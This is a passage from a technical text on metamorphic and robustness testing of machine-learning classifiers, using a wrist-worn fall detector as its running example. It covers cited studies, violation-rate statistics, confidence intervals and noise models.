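Model B has a milder form of the defect in the model that returns "sitting" for every window and so passes every must-hold test. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that accurate image classifiers can have the same defect. They distinguished two kinds of error. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when a human observer's does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the observer's changes.

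Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated excessive invariance by building a network that can run backwards. Its last layer contains as many numbers as the image, but only some of them are class scores, and the rest do not affect the classification. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first, for all 1,000 classes.

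This network's error rate on ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, slightly lower than the 30.4% of the standard network ResNet-18. A similar attack worked on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which does not reward a model for using further evidence once a few features separate the classes.

Their pictures could differ from the originals by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the same defect within the small changes that researchers had trained models to withstand. Their digit images have pixel values between 0 and 1. One of the models had been mathematically proven to return the correct label for at least 87% of the test images under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4.

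For each of 100 images, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the 0.4 limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

| Images altered by up to 0.4 per pixel | Raters agreed on a new digit | Model with the proof agreed with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by the program | 37% | 63% |
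| 50 altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The model kept the original label for 96% of the images the program altered. (The paper's introduction gives its agreement with the raters as 60%, not 63%.) The proof was correct, but it used a must-hold relation outside the range where that relation is valid, because a change of 0.4 per pixel can turn one digit into another.

The other robust models did badly too. On the program's images that raters saw as a different digit from the original, a network with no robustness training agreed with the raters 51% of the time, while five robust models agreed only 8–27% of the time. Models trained to withstand larger changes generally agreed less. Even a model trained against changes below 0.1 per pixel was more prone to this error than one with no robustness training.

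Tramèr and colleagues explain the trade-off using ε\*, the size of the smallest change that gives a record a different true class. With any simple measure of size, some harmless changes are larger than ε\*. The model may still fail on those changes if a developer requires robustness only up to ε\*, but if the requirement goes beyond ε\*, the model has to give the same prediction after a change that alters the true class.

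The wrist sensor has the same problem. In the fall window from the previous section, a three-sample gap can erase the impact, but a 30-sample gap in the quiet part before it does no harm. If the tester limits gaps only by length, a limit of two samples leaves the harmless long gap untested, and a limit of 30 requires the model to report falls that are no longer in the data.

Testers are unlikely to have a perfect measure of a change's size. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because it would let anyone classify a new record by its nearest labelled neighbour. But a tester needs much less than that. For this relation, the validity range set earlier, which excludes gaps at the impact, is enough, even if nobody can say how similar two arbitrary windows are.

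Excessive invariance doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because a data set can contain regularities that don't hold outside it. In the digit collection, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains so under changes of 0.4 per pixel, so a model can use it as a shortcut. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training, the robust models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network. All these measurements come from one simple data set, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image task on which models had achieved strong robustness. The size of the effect on sensor data is therefore unknown.

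### Pairing must-hold with must-change tests

In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) edited about 200 short reviews and asked a language model whether each was positive or negative. Its answer stayed the same for 100% of the reviews after synonym replacement, 98.5% after typing errors and 96.5% after changes in word order. Negating the sentence, which should reverse the answer, changed it in only 28.5% of cases.

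That last figure probably makes the model look worse than it is. Some of the negated sentences are ungrammatical, such as one that begins "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable". The paper also lists as violations two negative reviews that the model called positive after negation, even though the relation requires that change.

In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, Jung and Chang (2026) used one edit of each kind to detect wrong answers while a model is in use. They collected 4,497 answers to mathematical word problems from five models small enough to run on local hardware. The must-hold edit added a sentence saying that all quantities are exactly as given. The must-change edit altered a condition, for example by reversing a comparison or doubling a number.

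Each edit can reveal a fault that the other misses. If a model has memorized "12" and gives that answer whatever the numbers are, it passes the must-hold test but fails the must-change test. A model that guesses at random usually passes the must-change test but fails the must-hold test.

| Violation | Among wrong answers | Among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed after the must-hold edit | 71.8% | 8.9% |
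| Answer stayed the same after the must-change edit | 11.4% | 10.3% |

Overall, 30.5% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, an answer that changes after the must-hold edit has about a 78% chance of being wrong, while one that stays the same after the must-change edit has about a 33% chance, barely above the overall rate. Jung and Chang combined the results of both edits with other evidence, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, into a score that ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 86.3% of the time. This fell to 85.4% without the must-change results and to 76.4% without the must-hold results.

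The must-change edit may have added so little partly because wrong answers were unstable. Most of them changed even after a harmless edit, so they would tend to change after a must-change edit too and pass the test. Some edits were also defective, because doubling a number that plays no part in the calculation leaves the correct answer unchanged. Nobody checked how often this happened. The study therefore shows that memorized answers were too rare in these problems to help much in spotting errors, but not that testers can leave out must-change relations.

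### When a damaged record shows no known class

A must-change relation is easiest to state when the changed record clearly matches a different activity, as a constant reading of 1 g matches rest. Heavy damage often leaves a record that matches no activity. Suppose the radio fails in mid-stride and the software repeats a reading of 1.4 g for the whole window. A resting sensor would read 1 g, and no everyday movement produces a steady 1.4 g for 2.56 seconds, so sitting, walking and fall are all wrong labels.

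The best solution is a reject option, which lets the classifier return "unknown", for example when its highest class score is below a threshold. The relation can then require "unknown" as the output. If the model has no reject option, the tester can use a directional relation that requires the highest score to drop by a stated amount. A model may well fail this relation, because in Karanam and Bhargav's test, negation changed the model's confidence by only 0.0145 on average.

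The weakest requirement, that the new prediction differ from the original class, is suitable only if predicting any other class would do little harm. Here a false "fall" would meet this requirement, and someone might call an ambulance.

Tramèr and colleagues put images that nobody can label into a "garbage class" and do not count a model's predictions on them as errors. This is reasonable for comparing models in a laboratory but too lenient for a fall detector, which acts on every prediction.

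A reject option also needs a must-hold test, because a model that always returns "unknown" would pass every test on damaged records. Below the lower border, "unknown" should count as a violation, like a wrong class. Jung and Chang guarded against the same problem with a system that returned high-scoring answers immediately. For the others, it asked the model twice more and declined to answer unless at least two of the three answers agreed. This raised the accuracy of the answers it gave from 69.5% to 85.8%. It declined 845 problems, and the model's first answer was wrong on 757 of them.

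A system can always raise its accuracy on the problems it answers by declining more often, so Jung and Chang decided beforehand that the share of all problems answered correctly must not fall. That share was 69.5% without the system and 69.6% with it. They rejected a stricter version that was 90.2% accurate on the problems it answered because it answered only 63.5% of all problems correctly.

### Searching for the breaking point

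A sweep takes little compute for one kind of change and a fast model, but the number of runs grows quickly with more kinds of change. In *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, Spieker and Gotlieb (2019) tested an image classifier with seven kinds of change. Rotation had 36 settings and shear 18, which made 59 versions of each image, or 590,000 for their 10,000 images. Instead of running them all, they chose one version per image with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks one of several options for each new case, receives the reward for that option only, and learns which options work best in which cases.

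The classifier was right on 96.6% of the original images, 72.9% of images with randomly chosen changes, and 54.0% of images with changes chosen by the bandit. To find the smallest harmful rotation, Spieker and Gotlieb gave a reward of 10,000 for a failure at 5 degrees and halved it for every further 5 degrees, so a rotation of 10 degrees earns a higher average reward than one of 5 degrees only if it causes failures more than twice as often. They found that rotations of 10 degrees or more changed the predicted class of over 10% of the images.

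A search algorithm rewarded for finding failures will favour invalid tests if they cause the most failures. Spieker and Gotlieb allowed rotations of up to 90 degrees and upside-down images, and the model misclassified 92.4% of upside-down horses. Experts should therefore set the range of valid changes before the search begins.

*Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) locates the borders between a model's classes by repeated halving. The program takes two inputs that the model puts in different classes and tests the point midway between them. It keeps the half in which the class changes and repeats the step. After 20 steps, the distance between the two inputs is about a millionth of the original. On 48 models for wine quality, edible mushrooms and bank customers, the search ran the model about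 26 times on average for each border point. The paper does not study time series, but the method can also be applied to the size of a single change. If the class differs between a gap of 0 samples and a gap of 128, seven halvings are enough to find two neighbouring gap lengths at which it differs.

But halving can miss the border that matters most. Suppose the model returns "walking" for gaps of up to 20 samples, "fall" from 21 to 30, "walking" again from 31 to 70, and "sitting" beyond that. The search tests 64 samples first, gets "walking", and then tests only longer gaps. It ends at the border between 70 and 71 and never finds the false alarm that starts at 21. Zhu and Bayley also tried moving away from one input in steps until the class changed, and then halving. Steps of 10 samples or fewer would find the false alarm.

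If a search finds no border, the model may be very robust or may ignore its input, and a must-change test would distinguish the two. Zhu and Bayley found no borders in two of the bank models because both models put every customer in the same class.

### Several changes at once

A real window can be noisy, incomplete and slightly late at the same time, and a model that is accurate under each problem separately may not be accurate under all three together. *TestifAI* defines a test as a list of severity levels, one for each kind of change. For example, (2, 4, 2) might mean contrast at level 2, scale at level 4 and blur at level 2. The robustness score is the model's accuracy on inputs with all these changes applied.

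With three kinds of change and levels from 0 (no change) to 5, there are 6³ = 216 such tests. One of them changes nothing, 15 involve one change, 75 involve two, and 125 involve all three. The method avoids running the 125 largest combinations:

1. The user chooses the changes and the severity levels.
2. The program runs every test that involves at most two changes. It works in batches of 100 records and stops early when the accuracy of successive batches differs by less than 0.005. Since the accuracy of a batch of 100 is always a whole percentage, this means that successive batches must have exactly the same number of correct answers.
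3. It trains a random forest on the results to predict, from the severity levels alone, how likely the model is to classify a record correctly.
4. The user asks about a region, such as "blur above 2 and contrast at least 3", and the program averages the measured and predicted accuracies for all tests in it.

With three changes, the program runs 91 of the 216 tests, which saves 58% of the work. With four changes, it runs 171 of 1,296.

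*TestifAI* also describes a simpler method for changes that act independently, which is to multiply the accuracies measured with each change. If accuracy is 0.9 with one change and 0.8 with another, the predicted accuracy with both is 0.72. But the model also makes mistakes on unchanged records, and multiplying counts those mistakes twice. One model in the study was right on 82.2% of unchanged records. Two harmless changes would leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but the formula predicts 0.822 × 0.822, or 67.6%. Even among records the model gets right when unchanged, the same fragile ones may fail under both changes, which would make the prediction too low. The random forest does not depend on this formula.

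The researchers tried the method on five tasks (handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions) and ran all the tests in full for comparison. More than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, although these include the tests that the forest was trained on. None of those training tests had all three changes at level 3 or above, and in that region the largest error in the average was 10.9 points. This is too coarse to check a 1% limit, but good enough to show which combinations are worth testing in full. Stopping early raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on four of the tasks and made no difference on the fifth.

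The method does not determine whether a combination is still valid. The researchers suggest using KID, a measure of image realism for which lower is better, and found that adding up severity levels is a poor substitute. Two combinations applied to one image both had a total severity of 10, but one had a KID of 0.043 and was probably valid, while the other had a KID of 0.088 and probably was not. KID isn't reliable either, because images with equal KID values were sometimes recognizable and sometimes not.

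Noise arises in the wrist sensor before the radio loses any readings, so a test should add the noise first and create the gap afterwards. The repeated reading in the gap then stays flat, as it would in a real record. In the opposite order, the test would add noise to readings that the software had copied. Fixing the order also reduces the number of tests for three changes to 216, from the 916 needed to try every possible order.

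Experts can check the combinations without labelling all of them. The engineer applies noise, gap and shift together, each at the lower border found for that change alone, and has experts label the resulting windows blind. If they still recognize the class, milder combinations are probably valid too. If they don't, the lower borders are too high for combined tests, and the engineer has to reduce them there.

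## Why must the original input be classified correctly first?

Suppose the wrist model labels a window of walking as "sitting". The tester drops five samples, and the model returns "sitting" again. It passes the must-hold test by repeating its mistake, and would have failed if it had switched to the correct label, "walking". Must-change tests can go wrong too. If the tester replaces every reading in that window with constant gravity, "sitting" becomes the correct label, but the model fails because its output didn't change.

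A test counts only if the model classifies the source input correctly. Within the validity range of a must-hold relation, the true class stays the same, so the model is still right if its answer stays the same and wrong if its answer changes. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* used only time series that its classifier had classified correctly. For each class, kind of change and intensity, it measured the share of these series that the classifier still assigned to the same class.

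### The violation rate

The violation rate is the complement of that share:

*V* = (number of source inputs right before the change and wrong after it) / (number right before the change)

The wrist model gets 900 of its 1,000 held-out windows right. Suppose the tester applies the same small gap to all 1,000, with these made-up results:

| Answer before the change | Windows | Same answer after | Changed to the right class | Changed to a wrong class |
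|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 855 | – | 45 |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 | 15 | 25 |

The violation rate is 45/900, or 5.0%. Another 900 windows would give a slightly different figure, so the tester should add a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. With measured rate *p*, *n* tests and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

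(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 45 failures in 900 tests, the limits are 3.8% and 6.6%. The specification for the wrist sensor allowed at most 1%, so this model clearly fails it. The method also gives a sensible interval when nothing fails, such as 0% to 11% for 30 tests.

Without the prerequisite, the tester would count all 85 changed answers and get a rate of 8.5%, which is too high because nearly half of those changes come from windows that the model already had wrong. The drop in accuracy, from 90% to 87%, understates the failures because the 15 corrections cancel out 15 of the 45 failures.

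Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives the size of the change in accuracy as |(1 − 2*A*)(1 − *A*\*)|, where *A* is the accuracy before the change and *A*\* is the share of answers that stay the same. With two classes, this is exact if right and wrong answers are equally likely to change. A model with 90% accuracy that changes 10% of its answers then loses 8 percentage points. A model with 50% accuracy loses nothing however many answers it changes, because as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong.

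Researchers have used several other measures, and on the wrist model's results they give quite different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 45 / 900 | 5.0% |
| Negative flip rate | 45 / 1,000 | 4.5% |
| All changed answers | 85 / 1,000 | 8.5% |
| Accuracy after the change | 870 / 1,000 | 87.0% |
| Accuracy after, relative to before | 870 / 900 | 96.7% |

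The negative flip rate comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares an old and a new version of a model instead of an old and a new input. The rate is a share of all samples, so a model with low accuracy can score well simply because it has fewer right answers to lose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, divides the accuracy after the change by the accuracy before it, so that the score depends less on the model's original accuracy. The accuracy after the change is also the robustness score in *TestifAI*. The ratio still lets the 15 corrections cancel out 15 failures.

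*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), also about model updates, treats a change from one wrong answer to another as benign. That may not be true of a fall detector, because a walking window whose prediction changes from "sitting" to "fall" now raises a false alarm. The 25 windows that changed from one wrong class to another do not belong in the violation rate, but the tester should check which classes they changed to.

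Tests on language models show how often the prerequisite matters in practice. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* compared the outcomes of 561,267 tests with the true labels of the source inputs:

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

More than a quarter of all tests passed even though the original answer was wrong. Among right answers the relation failed in about 17% of cases (11 out of 64), and among wrong answers in about 27% (10 out of 37). (The paper gives an overall failure rate of 18%, although the two failing cells add up to 21%.)

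The prerequisite is only as reliable as the labels. One task in that study was to name the relation between two people or things in a text, and 87% of the source answers counted as wrong. Many of them may have been right, because the data set lists several valid relations for a text and the researchers had picked one at random as the label. A tester who applied the prerequisite there would have discarded nearly all the tests, including many that may have been sound.

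### The prerequisite keeps the easier inputs

Each model chooses its own test set under this rule, because its mistakes drop out. A weak model keeps mainly the easy windows, which are probably also the ones that best survive a small change. Suppose a rival to the wrist model gets only 700 of the 1,000 windows right, and 28 of these turn wrong after the change:

| | Wrist model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
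| Right before the change | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, wrong after it | 45 | 28 |
| Violation rate (95% interval) | 5.0% (3.8–6.6%) | 4.0% (2.8–5.7%) |
| Right both before and after, out of all 1,000 | 85.5% | 67.2% |
| Wrong after, among the 680 that both get right | 17 (2.5%) | 27 (4.0%) |

When the tester compares the two models on the same windows, the rival no longer looks sturdier. The wrist model's failure rate is higher because of the 220 windows that only it classified correctly at first. It misclassified 28 of these (12.7%) after the input was changed. The rival misclassified the original versions, so these windows don't count towards its rate.

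Even on the shared windows, the gap of ten failures might be due to chance, depending on how many failures the two models share. If the rival fails on the same 17 windows as the wrist model and on ten more, a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about once in 500 trials. If the two models never fail on the same window, a split as uneven as 17 to 27 would occur by chance about once in six trials. The tester should therefore record which windows each model fails on as well as how many.

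*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark that attacks models which make decisions from text and images, tests each model on the samples that model gets right, so this caution applies to its rates. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) drew the images for all 18 of its models from a common set of 1,000. A common starting set makes the comparison fairer, but if the tester keeps only the inputs that every model gets right, each added model makes the set smaller and easier.

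Another check multiplies the share of right answers that stay right after the change by the original accuracy. This gives 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% for the wrist model and 0.96 × 0.70 = 67.2% for the rival. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) did this for a kind of neural network that learns from a continuous stream of data. When the attacker had full access to the model, the training method that had been best overall still led on all four data sets when results were averaged over attack strengths. At one fixed strength, a different method led on one of the four. The product measures how many answers a user can rely on, but it doesn't distinguish answers that were already wrong from those the change made wrong.

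A reader can't detect any of this from the violation rate alone. The tester should also report the rate's two counts and interval, and the accuracy before and after the change. If the report compares models, it should include their results on the shared inputs. As with the curves for increasing magnitudes, the tester should give all of these for each class as well as overall.

### What can be tested without labels

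Checking that the original input is classified correctly requires labels, which metamorphic testing was meant to make unnecessary. Spieker and Gotlieb chose not to require this check and counted every changed prediction as a failure. This let them use unlabelled images, but they acknowledged that some of the changes could be corrections.

Without labels, a changed answer in a valid must-hold test still reveals an error, and the tester can also bound the violation rate using the model's accuracy *A* on similar labelled data and the share *c* of all answers that change. The rate is highest, at *c*/*A*, if every changed answer was originally right. It is lowest if as many of the changed answers as possible were originally wrong, at (*c* − (1 − *A*))/*A*, or zero if that is negative. For the wrist model, with *A* = 90% and *c* = 8.5%, the violation rate could be from 0% to 9.4%. Spieker and Gotlieb's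 image classifier was right on 96.6% of the original images, so if 10% of its answers changed, the rate must be between 6.8% and 10.4%. Label-free testing is therefore much more informative for accurate models.

People can also label only the inputs that fail, as *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* suggests. If 8.5% of the wrist sensor's 33,750 daily windows changed class, people would have about 2,870 to label. This would separate the corrections from the real failures, but it would miss every wrong class that stayed the same. In that study, nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers passed their tests.

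Directional relations depend less on the original input being classified correctly. If a model misses a real fall by giving it a score of only 0.3, making the impact harder should still not lower the score to 0.2. The tester has to know that the window shows a fall, but the model doesn't have to classify it correctly.

### Crane markers and reflections

In *A Two-phase Metamorphic Approach for Testing Industrial Control Systems*, Sudheerbabu, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) made the prerequisite part of the relation. They tested a program that locates the load hanging from a crane. The frame that holds the load has three markers, one at the top and two at the sides. A camera sends the program the coordinates of up to 26 bright points, which may include reflections from water, snow or dust. The program must pick out the three markers or report that it cannot find them. If it fails, the crane can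 move into an unsafe state.

The relation came from the system's requirements. If the program identifies the markers correctly without reflections, it should also identify them correctly when reflections are added. This is written as *f*(*X*ₛ) ≡ *f*(*X*ₛ ∪ *X*ₙ), where *X*ₛ is the set of true markers and *X*ₙ is the set of added reflections.

The researchers took 625 source inputs from the system's logs, each with only three points, all correctly identified. They checked that the markers had not moved further between entries than the load could move. Then they ran all 625 inputs through the program again to confirm that it still identified the points correctly, so any later failure could only come from the reflections.

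In the exploration phase, each input received between 1 and 23 random points, with ten tests for each number of points, making 625 × 23 × 10 = 143,750 tests. Only 135 failed, or 0.09%. In 39 of these the program chose the wrong points, and in 96 it found no markers although they were there. In many of the failures, two or three of the random points happened to form the same pattern as the true markers.

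In the exploitation phase, the researchers targeted this weakness by copying either the two side markers or all three, placing the copy elsewhere in the picture, and rotating it by 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees.

| Added points | Tests | Wrong points chosen | Markers not found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 23 at random | 143,750 | 39 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Copy of the two side markers | 2,400 | 7 | 74 | 3.4% |
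| Copy of all three markers | 2,400 | 92 | 0 | 3.8% |

Only unrotated copies made the program choose the wrong points. Each session had at most 625 unrotated copies, so at least 14.7% of the unrotated copies of all three markers caused a failure. The program's failure rate is therefore 0.09%, 3.8% or about 15%, depending on which reflections the tester adds. None of these rates can be used to predict how often the crane would fail at work, because that depends on how often real reflections form such patterns.

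An exact copy of all three markers may also fall outside the relation's validity range. The copy and the original look the same in a single picture, so the program would need the load's position from a moment earlier to distinguish them. Without it, "not found" might be the best answer, even though it counts as a failure under the relation.

### Six possible verdicts

A test that does not count still needs an entry in the results, because otherwise nobody can tell how many tests the tester excluded or why. Li and colleagues, whose MR cards for models of fluid flow appeared earlier, distinguish six verdicts. The wrist-sensor examples below adapt them to a classifier:

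| Verdict | Meaning | Wrist-sensor example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The relation holds within its tolerance | A correctly classified walking window loses five samples and is still "walking" |
| Fail | The relation fails in a valid test | The same window becomes "fall" |
| Skip | A prerequisite is missing | The model already had the source window wrong |
| Outside the relation's domain | The changed input is one to which the relation does not apply | The gap covers the impact of a fall |
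| Tolerance problem | The difference is too small to separate from measuring error | A score drops by 0.001, but rounding alone can shift it by 0.002 |
| Inconclusive | The stored evidence is insufficient | Nobody recorded which samples the gap removed |

Li and colleagues choose between these verdicts by assessing separately how badly the output breaks the relation and how far the changed input lies outside the relation's domain. They count a violation against the model only if it is large and the input is well inside the domain.

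They tried the method on simulations of the flow past a cylinder, air flowing over a wing section, the spread of heat, and Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid motion.

| Relation | Model and task | Decision before testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the grid points only renumbers the output | Wing section | Accept | 60 of 60 passed |
| Flipping the channel flips the flow | Cylinder, original off-centre grid | Stress test only | 180 of 180 failed |
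| The imbalance in the fluid is at most 1.5 times that of the reference simulation | Cylinder | Use as a rough check | 162 of 162 passed |
| The flow has zero divergence, as in a fluid of constant density | Wing section | Reject, because the air's density varies | Not run |
| Shifting a repeating pattern shifts the prediction | Heat and Burgers | Accept | 24 of 24 passed |
| The total quantity stays constant in a repeating pattern | Heat and Burgers | Accept, with a measured tolerance | 24 of 24 failed |
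| Shifting a pattern between fixed boundaries shifts the prediction | Heat and Burgers | Reject, because the shift creates a different problem | Not run |

The two rejections matter most here because both tests would have been easy to run and would have produced failures from which we could learn nothing about the model.

Li and colleagues also planted ten faults in the software around the cylinder model and tested each one 30 times, using six trained versions of the model and five random orders of the grid points. The relations caught four faults in every run, five in none, and one in 20 of the 30 runs. The Wilson interval for that last fault is 49% to 81%, but it is misleading because the result depended on the model version. The relations caught the fault in all 20 runs with four of the versions and in none of the 10 runs with the other two, which had wider or deeper networks.

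### When tests are not independent

The Wilson formula assumes that the tests are independent. The 180 failures in the table came from six versions of one model, three simulated flows and ten moments in each flow. Successive moments are nearly alike, so Li and colleagues use such totals only to describe the results and do not calculate an interval from them.

Wrist data have the same problem. Suppose the 900 correct windows come from 20 wearers, 45 from each. If one person's windows tend to fail together, the 900 windows provide less information than 900 windows from 900 people would. A standard correction divides the number of windows by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per wearer and *ρ* is the correlation between failures in the same wearer's windows. With *m* = 45 and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 3.2, so the 900 windows provide about as much information as 281 independent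 ones. The interval for a 5.0% violation rate widens from 3.8–6.6% to 3.0–8.2%.

When a change is random, the tester can apply it to the same window many times, and *DecisionRobust* defines two failure rates for this case. The per-variant rate is the share of all changed inputs that fail, and the per-sample rate is the share of source inputs with at least one failing variant. If the tester adds noise 20 times to each of 900 windows and 360 of the 18,000 variants fail, the per-variant rate is 2%. The per-sample rate could be 2%, if all 20 variants fail for 18 windows, or 40%, if one variant fails for each of 360 windows.

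The per-variant rate better estimates how often a user would see a changed answer, while the per-sample rate shows how many windows fail on at least one draw. The per-sample rate grows with the number of draws, so it means little unless the tester states that number. If every draw has an independent 2% chance of failure, 2% of windows fail after one draw and 33% after 20. The 18,000 variants made by drawing noise 20 times for each of 900 windows are also not independent tests, so the tester should calculate the confidence interval by treating each window or, better, each wearer as one unit.

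### When the model itself is random

A trained wrist model always returns the same class for the same window, but a language model may not. Suppose it answers a question correctly half the time, at random. If the first answer is right, the question meets the prerequisite, but the next answer has a 50% chance of being counted as a "violation" even if the question is unchanged. The tester therefore has to run the source input several times and accept it only if the answer is consistently right. The tester can also run an unchanged copy alongside the changed one to measure how many failures occur by chance.

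*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reran all 99,099 tests that had failed the first time, for a total of ten runs each. Of these, 28% failed every time and 62% failed in at least six runs. The researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern, but more than a third of the failures occurred in half of the runs or fewer. They did not rerun the tests that had passed, so the results cannot show how many passed by chance. Failing in all ten runs was also a poor sign of a real fault, since 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms did so.

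*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) tested question-answering systems that look up documents before they answer. The researchers asked each question twice with a small document collection and twice with a large one, to separate lasting changes in the answer from random ones. They found lasting changes in meaning for 40 of 400 questions from one data set and 5 of 200 from another. For 35 of the 40, none of the four answers matched the reference answer word for word, so the change did not affect the accuracy score.

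### When the test involves retraining

Randomness is harder to avoid in tests of the training program. A neural network usually starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. If a tester changes the data, trains again and sees a different answer, the cause may be the change, a bug or the new starting weights.

Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, dealt with this by training many times. They tested two programs that train networks to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 5,216 images for training and 624 for testing. Their seven relations required the results to stay much the same if someone blurred, flipped, mirrored, rotated or sharpened all the images, or added scattered dots or a small rectangle near the border. For each relation, they trained 30 networks on the original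 images and 30 on the changed ones. They then compared the two groups' answers for each test image in three ways:

- **Majority vote:** do most networks in both groups choose the same class?
- **Class counts:** do the groups divide their votes in significantly different proportions, according to a chi-square test or, for small counts, Fisher's exact test?
- **Scores:** do the average scores for the class differ significantly, according to a *t*-test or a permutation test, which checks how often randomly regrouping the scores gives as large a difference?

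For example, if 25 of the 30 original networks and 23 of the 30 others output "pneumonia", the majority answer is the same in both groups, and the difference in counts could easily be due to chance. The scores can still differ clearly between the groups. In the paper's illustration, six original networks score a class between 0.71 and 0.79, while six others score it between 0.51 and 0.57, though all twelve rank it highest.

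Even if the change had no effect, comparing scores on 624 images at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 31 false alarms. A tester therefore needs a stricter threshold for each image or a limit on how many images may show a significant difference.

The expected counts also need care. An earlier paper, *Statistical Metamorphic Testing of Neural Network Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2021), gives an example in which 30 original networks split their votes 3, 15 and 2 among three classes, and 30 others split theirs 3, 9 and 8. The example is inconsistent, because each group's votes add up to 20 rather than 30. The printed formula also treats the original group's votes as exact expectations, although they vary by chance. It gives a value of 20.4, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference. A test that allows for chance in both groups gives 5.1,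 and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 8% of the time.

Rehman and Izurieta planted faults in the X-ray programs to see whether the method finds bugs. Most of the 103 faults were invalid, crashed the program or made no difference, which left seven usable ones in each program. The relations detected six of the seven in both programs, whichever comparison the researchers used.

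The tests missed the same numbered fault in both programs. It made every trained network return the same class with the same score for every test image, whatever the training data. Like the wrist model that always returns "sitting", such networks pass every must-hold test, but checking their answers on the source inputs would reveal the fault. The test set contains 390 images with pneumonia and 234 without, so a network that always gives the same answer misclassifies at least 234.

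A tester who only needs the violation rate of one finished wrist model can skip the retraining. To find out whether a new training method makes such models more robust, engineers have to train several models with each method, because a difference between one model from each may come from their starting weights.

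## How are relations for noise built?

A must-hold relation for noise requires the classifier to give a record the same class when its readings are slightly wrong. To turn this into a test, an engineer has to choose what kind of error to imitate, how large to make it, and where in the processing to add it.

### Sources of noise and their models

Errors in measured records have different causes, and each cause needs its own model. In the table, *x*ᵢ is the *i*th original reading and *t*ᵢ is its time since the record began.

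| Typical cause | Model | Changed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise in the sensor | Independent Gaussian noise | *x*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ, with *e*ᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ |
| Rounding to steps of size *q* | Independent uniform noise | *x*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ, with *e*ᵢ equally likely to be anywhere from −*q*/2 to *q*/2 |
| Counting random events, such as photons | Poisson noise | A random count whose average is *x*ᵢ |
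| A loose contact or interference | Isolated spikes | *x*ᵢ + *h* for a few readings, *x*ᵢ for the rest |
| A sensor that warms up or ages | Slow drift | *x*ᵢ + *d* × *t*ᵢ |
| Wrong calibration | Change of gain | (1 + *g*) × *x*ᵢ |

Poisson noise grows with the signal. A count that averages 100 is typically off by 10, and one that averages 10,000 is typically off by 100. The wrist sensor doesn't count anything, so its tester can leave out Poisson noise.

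### Setting the size in decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise, where power is the average of the squared values. The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the power. In decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power) = 20 log₁₀(signal RMS / noise RMS)

Solving for the noise gives:

noise RMS = signal RMS × 10^(−SNR/20)

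If the wearer's movement has an RMS of 2 m/s², a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB means noise with an RMS of 2 × 10⁻¹ = 0.2 m/s². At 40 dB the noise is 0.02 m/s², at 6 dB it is about 1 m/s², and at 0 dB it is 2 m/s², the same as the signal. For Gaussian noise with mean 0, the RMS is the standard deviation σ, so at 20 dB the tester draws each error with σ = 0.2 m/s².

Gravity can distort this calculation. An accelerometer axis that points straight up reads about 9.8 m/s² at rest, so if the movement has an RMS of 2 m/s², the RMS of the raw readings on that axis is √(9.8² + 2²), or about 10 m/s². A tester who uses that figure to set a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB adds noise with an RMS of 1 m/s². This is half the RMS of the movement, so the ratio of movement to noise is only 6 dB.

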